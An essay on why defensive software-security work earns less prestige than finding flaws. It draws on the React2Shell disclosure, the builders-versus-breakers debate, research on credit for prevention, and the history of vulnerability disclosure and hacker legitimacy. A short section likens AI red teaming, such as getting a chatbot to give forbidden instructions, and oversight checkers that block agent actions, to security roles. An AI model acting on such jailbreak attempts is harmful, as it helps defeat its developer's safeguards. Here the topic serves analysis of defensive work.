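# Why defensive work draws less talent and prestige, and what changed that in software security

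## What is defensive work, and how would we know that it has low standing?

Defensive work in software security means keeping attackers from misusing computer systems. Defenders look for flaws before criminals use them, build safeguards, fix and update programs, and watch networks for intruders. Many of them have complained for years that their field admires attack more than defence. Over roughly three decades, legal protection, public credit, cash rewards, conferences and regulation have made part of this work, chiefly the hunt for flaws, far more attractive. We don't yet know whether people who test and supervise AI systems face the same problem and could use the same remedies.

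### One flaw and the people it passed through

React is a free library for building website interfaces. Parts of it run on the website's server, where React decodes the data that a visitor's browser sends. In November 2025 the developer Lachlan Davidson discovered that React did not check this data properly. Without logging in, anyone could send a specially built request that made the server run code of their choosing. A flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids is a *vulnerability*. A working method or program for using the flaw is an *exploit*. Davidson and his research partner, Sylvie, named this vulnerability React2Shell, and it scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

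*Finding* means discovering flaws so that someone can fix them. Sylvie said she spent about 36 hours searching for the flaw, and Davidson estimated that he spent well over a hundred before the exploit worked. On 29 November he reported the flaw to Meta, which created React, through its bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of valid flaws. He also kept the details private until a fix was ready. Under this practice, known as coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline.

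*Repairing* means fixing and maintaining systems. According to React's (2025) timeline, Meta's security researchers confirmed the report within a day, and the developers had a fix a day after that. They released it on 3 December under the identifier CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier so that different parties can be confident they mean the same one (CVE Program, *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*). The repair was still incomplete, because the owner of every affected website had to install the update.

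*Protecting* means building defences, ideally ones that stop a whole class of attacks. Vercel, a hosting company, maintains Next.js, a popular framework built on React. Its firewall blocked requests that looked like the exploit, but attackers can disguise a request, so Vercel's engineers also added a layer of defence to the environment where customers' programs run. The exploit relied on a JavaScript feature that turns text into running code, and the new layer blocked that step while React was running, so disguised requests failed too. In *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*, Vercel credited the team at Deno, which makes another JavaScript system, with shipping such a layer first.

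*Monitoring* means watching for attacks and responding to them. Amazon's security staff run decoy servers that exist only to attract attackers. Security Affairs reports in *AWS: China-linked threat actors weaponized React2Shell hours after disclosure* that these servers caught attempted attacks from infrastructure linked to two Chinese groups. CyberScoop reports in *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* that the security firm GreyNoise had observed more than 8.1 million attempted attacks by early January 2026.

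These are four kinds of task, and one person may do several of them. For instance, Vercel's new layer also alerted the security team whenever it stopped something, so the engineers who built the protection also built a monitoring tool. The list doesn't cover everyone who does defensive work. Within a software company alone, the CVE Program's *CVE DQAF Role Inventory* includes the finder, the coordinator who handles incoming reports, the person who writes the CVE record, the engineer who reproduces the flaw and the developer who writes the fix. Some of this work is triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious.

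### Finding is attack with a different ending

Until Davidson and Sylvie reported the flaw, they did what a criminal would have done, and it took the same skill. They hunted for a way in and wrote a program that took over a server. Sylvie compared the result to a nuclear bomb. The two friends were nervous enough about each other to sign a paper agreement on who could tell what to whom. Their decision to disclose the flaw made this defensive work.

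Vercel then blurred the line further by offering $50,000 for every new technique that got an exploit past its firewall. It paid $1 million for 20 of them. Five of the 20, worth $250,000 at the advertised price, came from Davidson and Sylvie, and Sylvie wrote that this programme supplied the vast majority of her bounty money. Vercel said it had set the price high partly to draw researchers away from the black market, where the same work also has buyers.

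The deal helped defence, because Vercel's staff turned each valid report into a permanent test and shipped 20 firewall updates in 48 hours. But people can admire a clever exploit whether its author reports it or sells it, so rewarding people for finding vulnerabilities may raise the standing of attack more than that of defence. The fame of people who find them is therefore poor evidence of how much anyone respects the work of repair, protection or monitoring.

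### "Builders versus breakers"

Security people have an older and cruder way of dividing their field, into builders and breakers. In a September 2008 blog post titled "Are You a Builder or a Breaker", Mark Curphey, who had founded the web security community OWASP, was disappointed that breakers still dominated after a decade. Ristic (2008), in *The world is full of penetration testers*, quoted the post and agreed. He had nothing against penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, but he was sad that so few people worked on defence out of conviction. He wrote that it sometimes felt as if only people paid to work on defence were on his side. The blog Financial Cryptography published another writer's guess, not based on any count, that the industry was 90% breaking and 10% building.

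The labels set off a quarrel on the Secure Coding mailing list in August 2011, after Gary McGraw's *Balancing All the Breaking with some Building* criticised the Black Hat security conference for emphasising attack. Hardly anyone in the exchange disputed that breaking was more glamorous. Stephen Craig Evans (2011), in *Re: informIT: Building versus Breaking*, thought that it brought more glamour and probably more reward. Arian Evans (2011), defending Black Hat in the same thread, called breaking "far sexier". Sergio Alvarez (2011), a reverse engineer and the fiercest advocate of the breakers, blamed the press for the glamour and said he greatly respected well-engineered products.

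They fought over whether breaking did any good. Stephen Craig Evans had seen malicious software that drew on published research, and he believed defenders would be better off if the researchers did not exist. Alvarez answered that products improve because researchers expose their faults, and invited him to compare Windows 2000 with Windows 7. Arian Evans made the more practical case: breakers produce concrete measurements, and defenders need those to win a budget, much as crash tests drove improvements in car safety. (The two sides even fell out over credit for the labels. Stephen Craig Evans gave it to Curphey, while Alvarez insisted that people had argued about builders and breakers since before the 1990s.)

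Chris Schmidt (2011) worried instead that the two groups rarely met and so misunderstood each other's craft. Alvarez thought this natural, since few people have a passion for both. Arian Evans, however, signed his message "Builder and Breaker".

Only Kevin Wall (2011) offered anything like data. He asked for a show of hands at a local OWASP meeting, and breakers outnumbered builders by at least three to two. Of the 35 to 40 people in the room, about five called themselves software developers. This was one meeting in one town, and a head count doesn't directly measure whom those people admired.

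The labels are also too imprecise for this question. "Breaker" covers both the thief and Davidson, while "builder" covers the engineer who designs a safeguard and, on a loose reading, any programmer. Neither label fits someone who watches for intrusions, and someone who patches old systems fits them poorly. OWASP's own scheme had three groups, builders, breakers and defenders, according to its archived page *Builders*. McGraw, by contrast, took defence to mean building software securely in the first place, and he dismissed intrusion monitoring and firewalls as "little more than a cardboard shield". So when someone in these debates claims that defence has low standing, the claim could be about any of several kinds of work.

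### Standing, pay, legal safety and numbers

*Standing* is how highly peers regard a kind of work. It is easy to confuse with three other things that can make work attractive or show that people are doing it.

| | What would measure it | What else could move the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Awards, invited talks, credit by name, surveys of practitioners | Organisers' tastes; customs about who gets thanks |
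| Pay | Salaries, bounty income | Too few applicants; tedium or stress that employers must pay for |
| Legal safety | Prosecutions, lawsuits and legal threats over good-faith research | Researchers who stay silent out of fear, which lowers the count |
| Number of workers | Jobs, vacancies, turnover | Laws that oblige companies to hire; the growth of computing in general |

Pay is the easiest evidence to look up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives a median of $129,180 a year in the United States in 2025. These analysts plan and carry out security measures, so most of them do protective and monitoring work, which pays well. The Bureau expects their number to grow by 21% between 2025 and 2035. Neither figure shows how their peers regard them. An employer may have to pay more because a job is dull and few people apply. *Financial Cryptography* made this point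 unkindly about the breakers in 2008, remarking that rubbish collection can be well paid too. Ristic's complaint is a more useful clue, because salaries will not reveal whether people do one kind of work for love and another only for wages.

Vacancies are just as ambiguous. NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces June 2025 figures showing 457,398 cybersecurity openings and 1,251,007 people employed, or about 37 openings for every 100 workers. Low esteem could produce such a gap, but so could fast growth or unrealistic job advertisements. The employment total is also more than six times the Bureau's 192,900 analysts, so the figures depend heavily on who counts as a cybersecurity worker. Turnover data would help, since people leaving a well-paid job in large numbers is a stronger sign of low standing than unfilled posts are. But no head count measures talent, because a field can fill its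 posts and still fail to attract the most able people.

Legal safety can also change on its own. A company may issue a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith and within stated rules. This removes a danger to researchers without making anyone admire them. Conversely, hackers have often admired other hackers who risked prison.

There is some direct evidence about standing, and not all of it supports the complaint that defensive work ranks low. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked practitioners in 2008 which jobs were "very cool". Government employees put the investigator of computer crime first, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IT Pros List Coolest Security Jobs* (2008). SANS Institute's *The 20 Coolest Cyber Security Careers* puts the threat hunter first, a person who searches an organisation's systems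 for intruders that automatic tools have missed. A SANS poster, *Coolest Careers in Cybersecurity 2023*, ranks threat hunting first, the red team (in-house attackers) second and forensics third. A monitoring job therefore came first, ahead of the attack jobs, in all three lists. The lists are only modest evidence, because SANS sells courses for these jobs and made the lists to attract students. The defensive jobs that came first also involve pursuing an attacker, while installing updates is not in the poster's top three.

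Credit by name is probably the better measure, because outsiders can check it. React's announcement thanks one person, Davidson, and is signed "The React Team". Vercel thanked him too, along with 16 researchers' accounts, two partner firms and the finance chief who approved the $1 million. The engineers who built the new protective layer are not on the list. One of the team, who posts on X as @jrsyo, worked on moving a vast number of old customer deployments onto the protected system and called this "the most boring side of it". The team's work had not been public until Vercel's post, and @jrsyo was a bit disappointed that some people had thought the firewall was the company's last line of defence.

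A list of thanks is limited evidence of standing, because companies commonly thank outsiders and leave out their own staff. CyberScoop also devoted an article to the defenders' sleepless fortnight, though the person it quoted was Vercel's chief technology officer. Still, the custom has a cumulative effect, since Davidson leaves with a public record of his achievement and the person who wrote the fix does not. Someone could measure this across thousands of flaws. *Enum: CreditType* shows that a CVE record can name the finder and reporter of a flaw, and also the developer, reviewer and verifier of its fix. Comparing how often each role is credited would show whether repairers go uncredited because the record has no place to name them or for some other reason.

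### Where work on AI fits

Three kinds of work on AI resemble these, though none matches perfectly. *Red teaming*, the closest to finding, is trying to make a system fail, on behalf of people who want it to be safe. A tester who gets a chatbot to give instructions that its developer forbids is using an attacker's skills to help defend the system, roughly as Davidson did with React.

*Oversight research* develops methods for people to monitor, check and correct AI systems. Designing a checker that blocks an AI agent's dangerous actions is a form of protecting, while running the checker daily and investigating its alarms is monitoring. The two may require quite different people.

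*Evaluation* is measuring what an AI system can do and how it behaves, and it partly fits every kind. An evaluator may come across an unknown fault, test whether a safeguard holds, confirm that a repair worked or track a system's behaviour after release. But an evaluation can also end without finding a fault, producing only a number or the conclusion that the system lacks some dangerous ability. An evaluator with a reassuring result has much less to show an audience than Davidson, who had a server that obeyed him.

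None of the three is an obvious counterpart to repair. Most people who retrain a model to remove a fault work for its developer, under other job titles.

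## Why does preventing harm earn less credit than exposing or causing it?

People who prevent harm got little credit for it long before anyone tested an AI system. At least four things could explain why. Nobody sees a disaster that was prevented. A single break-in proves that an attack works, but nothing comparable proves that a defence does. The people who could prevent a loss often aren't the ones who would suffer it. And breaking a system may deserve respect, because everyone learns from it. All four can be true, but they call for different remedies, and the last would mean that part of the gap in credit is fair.

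### Nobody sees the failure that didn't happen

The fullest account of this problem comes from factories. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. It examines why so few companies benefited from improvement methods that were known to work, using more than a dozen case studies conducted over a decade in industries such as cars, semiconductors, chemicals and oil.

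In Repenning and Sterman's model, a team's output equals the hours it works times its *capability*, meaning how much each hour yields. Time spent on maintenance, training and root causes slowly builds capability, while wear, staff changes and ageing designs reduce it. A team that needs more output today can get it by skipping maintenance, and for a while this has no downside. They call this time a "grace period".

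Suppose a team spends 36 hours a week producing and 4 on maintenance, just enough to hold its capability steady. It drops the maintenance, and output rises by 11%. If capability then decays by 2% a month, the gain is almost gone after five months, and from the sixth month the team produces less than it did at the start, despite the extra hours. By then the cause is half a year old, so a manager who looks for a recent one will probably blame lazy staff and push them harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance.

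Managers also get misleading evidence that pressuring staff works. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a manager needs six more hours of productive work per person per week and pressures the staff to provide them. Each person gets two of those hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and the other four by cutting training, experiments and process improvement. The manager sees the extra output but can't see where the hours came from, and concludes that each person had six hours of slack rather than two. The harm from losing the other four hours appears later.

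Over time this shapes careers. A company with failing processes depends on people who can rescue failing projects, so it promotes them. Someone whose project never got into trouble has no rescue to cite. Repenning and Sterman call these rescuers "war heroes" and expect them to favour others like themselves once they run the company. One project leader told them that he or she had risen by rescuing projects.

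Their cases come from manufacturing and product development, along with maintenance at Du Pont's chemical plants and a BP refinery. None is about security, and the six-hour example is an illustration, not a measurement. The Du Pont case comes closest to a test. The company spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Plants that adopted a programme of planned maintenance then cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants were not assigned at random, so the ones that joined may have had better managers to begin with. A member of the team worried that managers would take people off the work as soon as the problems went down, and company-wide cuts did later limit the programme.

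In *Capability Erosion Dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) studied two software development organisations that had similar settings but diverged in capability. In their simulation, well-meaning managers adjust the workload step by step to find the best balance, and erode capability as they learn.

In security, the grace period for neglecting prevention can end overnight. Microsoft released a fix for certain Windows vulnerabilities in March 2017, and companies that ignored it avoided some work until May, when the WannaCry attack used those vulnerabilities to lock up computers around the world. Jalali (2017), in *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, tested whether experience teaches people to invest before an attack. Players ran an imaginary company for five simulated years and divided money between profit-making and three kinds of security: prevention,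 detection and response. Spending early cut profits at first but paid off once attacks began. The 38 professionals, who averaged 15 years' experience, did no better than 29 students with none. The experiment could have missed a modest difference because the groups were small, but it gives no sign that long experience in security leads people to invest earlier.

None of these studies measures credit directly, but two studies of disasters come closer because votes are a crude measure of credit. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with presidential votes across US counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending, although each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in future damage by the study's estimate. Over roughly the same period, the government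 spent about sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

This could mean that voters don't care about prevention, or that they never hear of it. To distinguish between these explanations, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, told people about the spending. They asked 2,932 Americans how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor who had, or had not, raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or for relief. Raising spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. Answers about an imaginary governor may not match real votes, but the two studies together suggest that people will reward prevention if someone tells them about it. The respondents only needed to hear that the governor had paid for prevention, not that it had worked, which is encouraging for people like Vercel's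 engineers.

Unlike voters, engineers presumably know what their close colleagues have been maintaining. Managers and outsiders should therefore misjudge preventive work more than close peers do, because they see less of it.

This difference in credit can also favour people who do harm on purpose. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagines the head of a US intelligence agency whose staff have discovered a way into Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would allow operations against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency's head gets credit for each successful operation abroad, but superiors will probably never learn of successful foreign operations against the US. The head therefore has more reason to keep quiet, even if reporting the flaw would do the country more good.

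### One success proves an attack, but nothing similar proves a defence

Security people often say that an attacker needs only one vulnerability while a defender has to be perfect. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor recalls a colleague who applied this to careers, joking that people who choose defence must be pretty dumb when attack is so much easier.

Suppose a defence stops each attempt with 99% probability, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that it stops 100 attempts in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Raising the defence to 99.9% cuts this to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts gets it back to about 63%. When an attempt succeeds, people will remember the defender for it.

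Treating each attempt as independent is a strong assumption. Trying the wrong key in the same lock 100 times is no better than trying it once. Most of the 8.1 million attempts on React2Shell were presumably variations on one exploit, so a website that had installed the complete fix did not face 8.1 million separate risks.

Anderson gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on repeated attempts against one defence. In his example, a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, can test for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, can test for 10 million. In a year Paddy finds about one bug and Brian about 10,000, but there is only about a 1% chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug, so Paddy can almost always still get in. Anderson prints 100,000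 bugs and 10%, which would take Brian ten times as many hours. The corrected figures make his argument stronger.

The calculation assumes that people find bugs at random and that Brian must remove them one at a time. Anderson describes some ways Brian's odds could improve. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, though he still needs far fewer resources than Brian. A better compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, might remove half of the dangerous bugs at once. Or designers could make the critical part of the system small enough to check completely. Both measures guard against bugs nobody has found yet, as Deno's and Vercel's layers did against disguised requests, but the people who build them have no particular bug to show for their work.

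Even a perfect record doesn't prove that a defence works. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that we can see that a system is insecure when someone breaks into it, but can never observe that it is secure, because a successful attack may come tomorrow. He had used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. That doesn't show that the password is safe, and nobody can disprove the claim that it will fail one day. A mathematical proof of security helps, but only against an attacker who stays within the proof's assumptions.

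Herley worried that pointless security advice piles up because a new attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify dropping one. The same logic makes it hard for a safeguard's designer to earn credit, since the designer can't show that the safeguard was necessary. This problem applies only to claims about an unlimited future, so a company could instead compare break-ins over one year among customers with and without a given safeguard. That would be real evidence, but while Davidson needed one request to a server, this comparison would take a year and produce a percentage.

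The asymmetry of proof is sound, but the popular inference that defenders are bound to lose is much weaker, and Gaynor rejects it. Defenders win whenever an attack costs more than it brings in, even if the system still has flaws. They can make attacks less profitable by limiting what a single flaw gives access to, or by making stolen data less useful. Monitoring also means that the intruder has to avoid detection at every step. If each step inside a network has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, and again the steps are independent, an intruder gets through ten steps unnoticed only 35% of the time.

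Defenders can also show other people an intruder they have caught, which may be why threat hunting does so well in the SANS Institute's lists. If so, defensive work has low standing less because it is defensive than because much of it never gives defenders an event they can show.

### The people who could prevent a loss often don't bear it

Anderson is better known for arguing that insecurity comes from bad incentives at least as much as from bad technology. His opening example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and proving the bank wrong was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money on things that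 worked. The countries differed in other ways too, but their technology was similar enough to make the comparison persuasive. It also suggests that prevention earns more credit when the employer bears the losses, since someone who stopped fraud at an American bank was saving the bank money and could put a figure on it.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In an example Anderson borrows from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects the machine, but wouldn't pay $1 to stop criminals from using the machine to attack Amazon. Amazon bears that loss but can't install the software on the owner's machine. The owner is best placed to do the defensive work but gains nothing from it, and so is unlikely to thank or pay anyone who offers to do it.

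Buyers who do want security have trouble recognising it. Anderson explains this with George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the "lemons", are worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car accepts that, so only lemons come to market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000, and the good cars stay unsold even though some buyers would have paid $3,000 for one.

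Software buyers are in much the same position. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes the two security economists as saying that nobody compensates developers for strengthening their code, because most users can't tell good security from bad. But being first to market can be worth a great deal, so Anderson thought it perfectly rational to ship a product on Tuesday and get it right by version 3. An engineer who asks for another month to make the product safe is asking the company to spend money on something its customers can't see.

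The lemons model is deliberately extreme, since software companies have reputations and big customers can hire their own testers. Other customers could rely on independent evaluation, but how well that works depends on who pays for it. Under an early American scheme, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. A later European scheme and its international successor, the Common Criteria, let the seller pay, so sellers could shop around for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations under this system and found none of them satisfactory, though one would expect disputed evaluations to be worse than most.

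These incentives explain low budgets for defence better than they explain low esteem. A company that doesn't pay for break-ins will hire too few defenders and listen to them too little, which probably lowers their standing somewhat inside the company. But that doesn't explain why engineers admire an exploit that nobody paid for, or why people who find flaws get more credit than people who repair them. A company that escapes the cost of its flaws has little reason to thank even the person who reports one.

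### Breaking a system is evidence of skill

Perhaps breakers have earned some of their extra credit. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes in *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research* (2008) that when he sees a security design by a stranger, he first asks what the designer has broken. Anyone can design a system that they can't break themselves, so a designer's failure to break their own system tells us little about its security if they are a novice, but much more if they have broken dozens of similar systems. Schneier thinks that security engineers must learn to see how systems fail, and that they learn this by repeatedly finding vulnerabilities.

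He even says that someone who has never broken anything has zero chance of producing a good design. That is surely too strong, but others have seen the weakness he describes. Gaynor, who argues for the value of defensive work, warns that developers tend to overestimate how hard their safeguards are to bypass, and wants red teams to measure the difficulty instead.

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) reports the one sizeable test of whether skill at building software goes with skill at breaking it. Teams in its contests wrote programs to a specification, attacked one another's programs and then repaired their own. Across three contests with 156 teams, those that had also built successfully were significantly better at finding security bugs. This supports a link between the skills, but it doesn't establish Schneier's claim that breaking makes people better builders, since able teams may have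 been good at both. Final scores rewarded the best builders and the best breakers, whereas the stated purpose of the fixing round was to identify duplicate bug reports.

This argument clearly justifies the gap in some cases and not in others, though nobody has measured the gap well enough to say what fraction it justifies. It gives a good reason to trust a designer with a record of breaking things over one without. It also supports generous credit for someone who reveals something new, as Davidson did, and less for the fifth example of a familiar mistake, which adds less to what people know.

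The argument barely applies to repair and monitoring. An engineer can move thousands of old systems to a safer version without ever having broken one, and the work takes patience and care more than an attacker's imagination. Defensive work can also produce new knowledge, since someone who catches and studies an intrusion may find a method that no researcher had thought of. Schneier values breaking largely as training for people who will go on to secure things. That is a reason to want designers who have been breakers, but not to admire breakers more than the designers they might become, or to leave the people who install the fixes out of the acknowledgments.

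## How did reporting software flaws become legal, respectable and credited by name?

Lachlan Davidson reported the React2Shell flaw to a company that had invited such reports, and React's developers thanked him by name when they released the fix. In the early 1990s, a hacker who found a similar flaw could expect the software's maker to ignore the report or treat the hacker as the real danger. Hackers first won respect in the late 1990s, and official bodies then began crediting them by name. Surprisingly, legal protection came last, and it is still incomplete.

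### Publishing flaws without permission

*Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, draws on dozens of interviews and on archives to trace how hackers became trusted experts. It argues that they did so by making it acceptable to publish flaws openly and by changing how the public saw hackers. A Shostack + Friends Blog post of the same title, written by someone who was present for much of this history, says the account captures it well and corrects only a detail about early work against surveillance.

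In the early 1990s the main official channel for warnings was CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff reviewed each report, sometimes removed information, and issued a rather vague advisory. In November 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post a flaw without review. The first archived message was about a recent CERT advisory. Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs* that a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the message's author for supplying the facts "without a bunch of legal noise".

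People with NASA and MITRE addresses were soon discussing flaws with hackers on the list. A system administrator could judge a post by whether it was correct, whoever had sent it, so hackers could build a reputation among people with jobs to offer. Some dropped their pseudonyms for this reason. One told Goerzen and Coleman of wanting to work in the industry and to have past achievements under a real name. (The list didn't stay a free-for-all. Chasin began moderating it in 1995 because of the noise, and moderators later kept out stolen card numbers and booby-trapped exploits.)

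Hackers called the practice of publishing everything about a flaw *full disclosure*. Supporters said that criminals already knew many of these flaws, and that administrators couldn't defend themselves against attacks they had never heard of. Opponents said that it armed attackers and amounted to extorting vendors, the companies that make the software. USENIX's *Network Police Blotter* discussed full disclosure under the heading "The Slaughter of the Innocents". InfoWorld's *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack* replied that readers had used published attacks to persuade their bosses to take security seriously, and complained that a small faction now wanted to make such material illegal.

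Goerzen and Coleman write in *Hacking Security* that vendors often dismissed reported flaws as "theoretical". The Boston hacker group L0pht took "make the theoretical practical" as its slogan. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released a program that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw and advised customers to protect their administrator accounts. L0pht showed that the attack was practical by writing L0phtCrack, a program that worked out the original passwords from the scrambled ones.

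Microsoft still took five years to act. Chris Wysopal, a member of L0pht, told SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations* that the company could have made the tool useless within months by improving its password system.

### Hats, journalists and job offers

The hackers also sought press attention. Cult of the Dead Cow, another group, adopted the motto "Global domination through media saturation" and in 1998 released Back Orifice, a program for controlling other people's Windows machines remotely. That year, members of L0pht told the US Senate that they could disrupt much of the internet in about half an hour.

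They also popularised a vocabulary for sorting hackers by intention. *Which Hat Is DilDog Wearing?* (Shaw, 2000) gives the definitions of the time, in which a white hat who finds a flaw alerts the vendor and a black hat uses it for "nefarious ends". L0pht fitted neither description, because criminals could use L0phtCrack as easily as administrators could. The group therefore coined "greyhat" for people who wouldn't rule out building a tool that someone could misuse. These labels probably made hiring easier, because a bank could more easily announce that it had employed a white hat than a hacker.

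Microsoft's attitude began to shift in the summer of 1997, when some of its staff took three of its loudest critics to dinner in Las Vegas. Its marketing director for Windows NT told a trade newspaper, "The hackers do a service." Peiter Zatko of L0pht, who was at the dinner, thought Microsoft's people had come under duress, and he nearly walked out. That August, *Beyond HOPE Hacks into Big Time* (Bunn, 1997) reported from a hacker conference that companies were hiring hackers to test their defences, and described L0pht as the community's rock stars. L0pht merged into a security company, @stake, in 2000. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company later hired hackers, including Window Snyder, who started a conference at Microsoft for outside researchers.

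It is unclear how much of this the hackers caused. The dotcom boom, the Year 2000 problem and the attacks of 11 September 2001 all increased spending on security, as Goerzen and Coleman acknowledge. The Code Red and Nimda worms, which spread through Microsoft's server software in 2001, must also have drawn attention to security. Goerzen and Coleman argue that these events created a demand for experts, and that the hackers' earlier work made them credible candidates. This is plausible, but the history relies heavily on the recollections of people for whom the strategy worked.

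Hackers in the "anti-security" movement refused the bargain because they thought only the underground should know about exploits. They broke into the professionals' own systems so often that the professionals came to see it as a rite of passage. Goerzen and Coleman instead regret that many hackers who took industry jobs lost their willingness to pick fights with vendors, which had made them effective.

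Employers were paying for skill at breaking in, so respect for these people did little for the administrators who had been quietly installing updates all along. It also didn't mean that software was now safe. In *A disaster foretold*, Cris Thomas, another L0pht member, grants that there is far more money and awareness than in the group's heyday, but thinks "the same problems are still there".

### Deadlines settled most of the dispute

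A vendor can easily ignore a private report that has no deadline. Immediate publication is harder to ignore because customers can see the problem, but attackers get the details at the same time as the vendor's engineers. With a fixed deadline, the engineers get a head start and the vendor knows that delay won't keep the flaw secret. A finder who applies the same deadline to every vendor is also harder to accuse of extortion, because the deadline doesn't single anyone out.

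CERT's caution had annoyed Bugtraq's first readers. In October 2000, CERT announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a fix existed, except in unusual circumstances (Hernan, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, 2000). It would credit the reporter unless the reporter objected. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) suggested that the policy might end a fight over disclosure that had lasted more than a decade, though CERT would still not publish exploit code.

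Alan Paller of the SANS Institute objected to the 45-day period, telling *Government Technology* that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he conceded that CERT could hardly please both camps. Elias Levy, who by then ran Bugtraq, attributed the new policy to younger programmers at CERT who had grown up with full disclosure. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still includes the 45-day period and credit for reporters, in almost the same words.

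Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that publicly disclosing a flaw makes the vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. The exact figure is uncertain because finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish, but the result is consistent with what the hackers said about vendors who stalled.

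Vendors today usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its details are published. If a vendor meets that deadline, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' products, publishes the details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, the team normally publishes anyway. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would also name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. Willis's reason was that the maker of a component often has a fix that companies using the component haven't yet passed on to their users. The team still applies the 90-day deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

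*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordinated disclosure as the de facto practice, with full disclosure surviving partly to deter vendors from refusing to cooperate. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) is consistent with this, finding that the vendor fixed the flaw before disclosing it in 78% of the cases studied, and that outsiders published before telling the vendor in ten cases, about 3%. Governments have also come to support the practice. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands published advice on setting up programmes to receive reports of software flaws (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

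The arrangement works only if nobody else finds the flaw before the deadline, and AI has made it more likely that someone will. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors in 2026 to keep a flaw secret for five days. Others independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready.

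In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list post, Stanley (2026) described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Stanley handles reports for large open-source projects, which keep them private for at most 90 days, and said the process was overloaded. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed on the same list, arguing that a flaw found by a language model should count as already public. If other projects adopt that view, much of disclosure could return to something like the early Bugtraq, this time because maintainers prefer it.

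### Respect arrived before legal safety

In 2005 Michael Lynn, who worked for the security company ISS, planned to show at the Black Hat conference that an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used, but Cisco and ISS cancelled the talk, and workers cut his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The two companies sued him, and he settled the next day, agreeing not to discuss the material further. The lawsuit was a real danger to Lynn, but it doesn't seem to have lowered his standing, since Juniper Networks, Cisco's main competitor, hired him within months.

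In 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to tell the DEF CON hacker conference about weaknesses in the tickets and fare cards of Boston's public transport. The transport authority sued them, and a judge ordered them not to speak. The order kept very little secret, because attendees already had the slides on a disc, and the authority's own court filing made public a confidential report that the students had written for it. Ten days later, after the conference had ended, a second judge lifted the order. He doubted that the law at issue, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covered telling an audience about a flaw. The authority later dropped the case, and the students agreed to help it improve the system.

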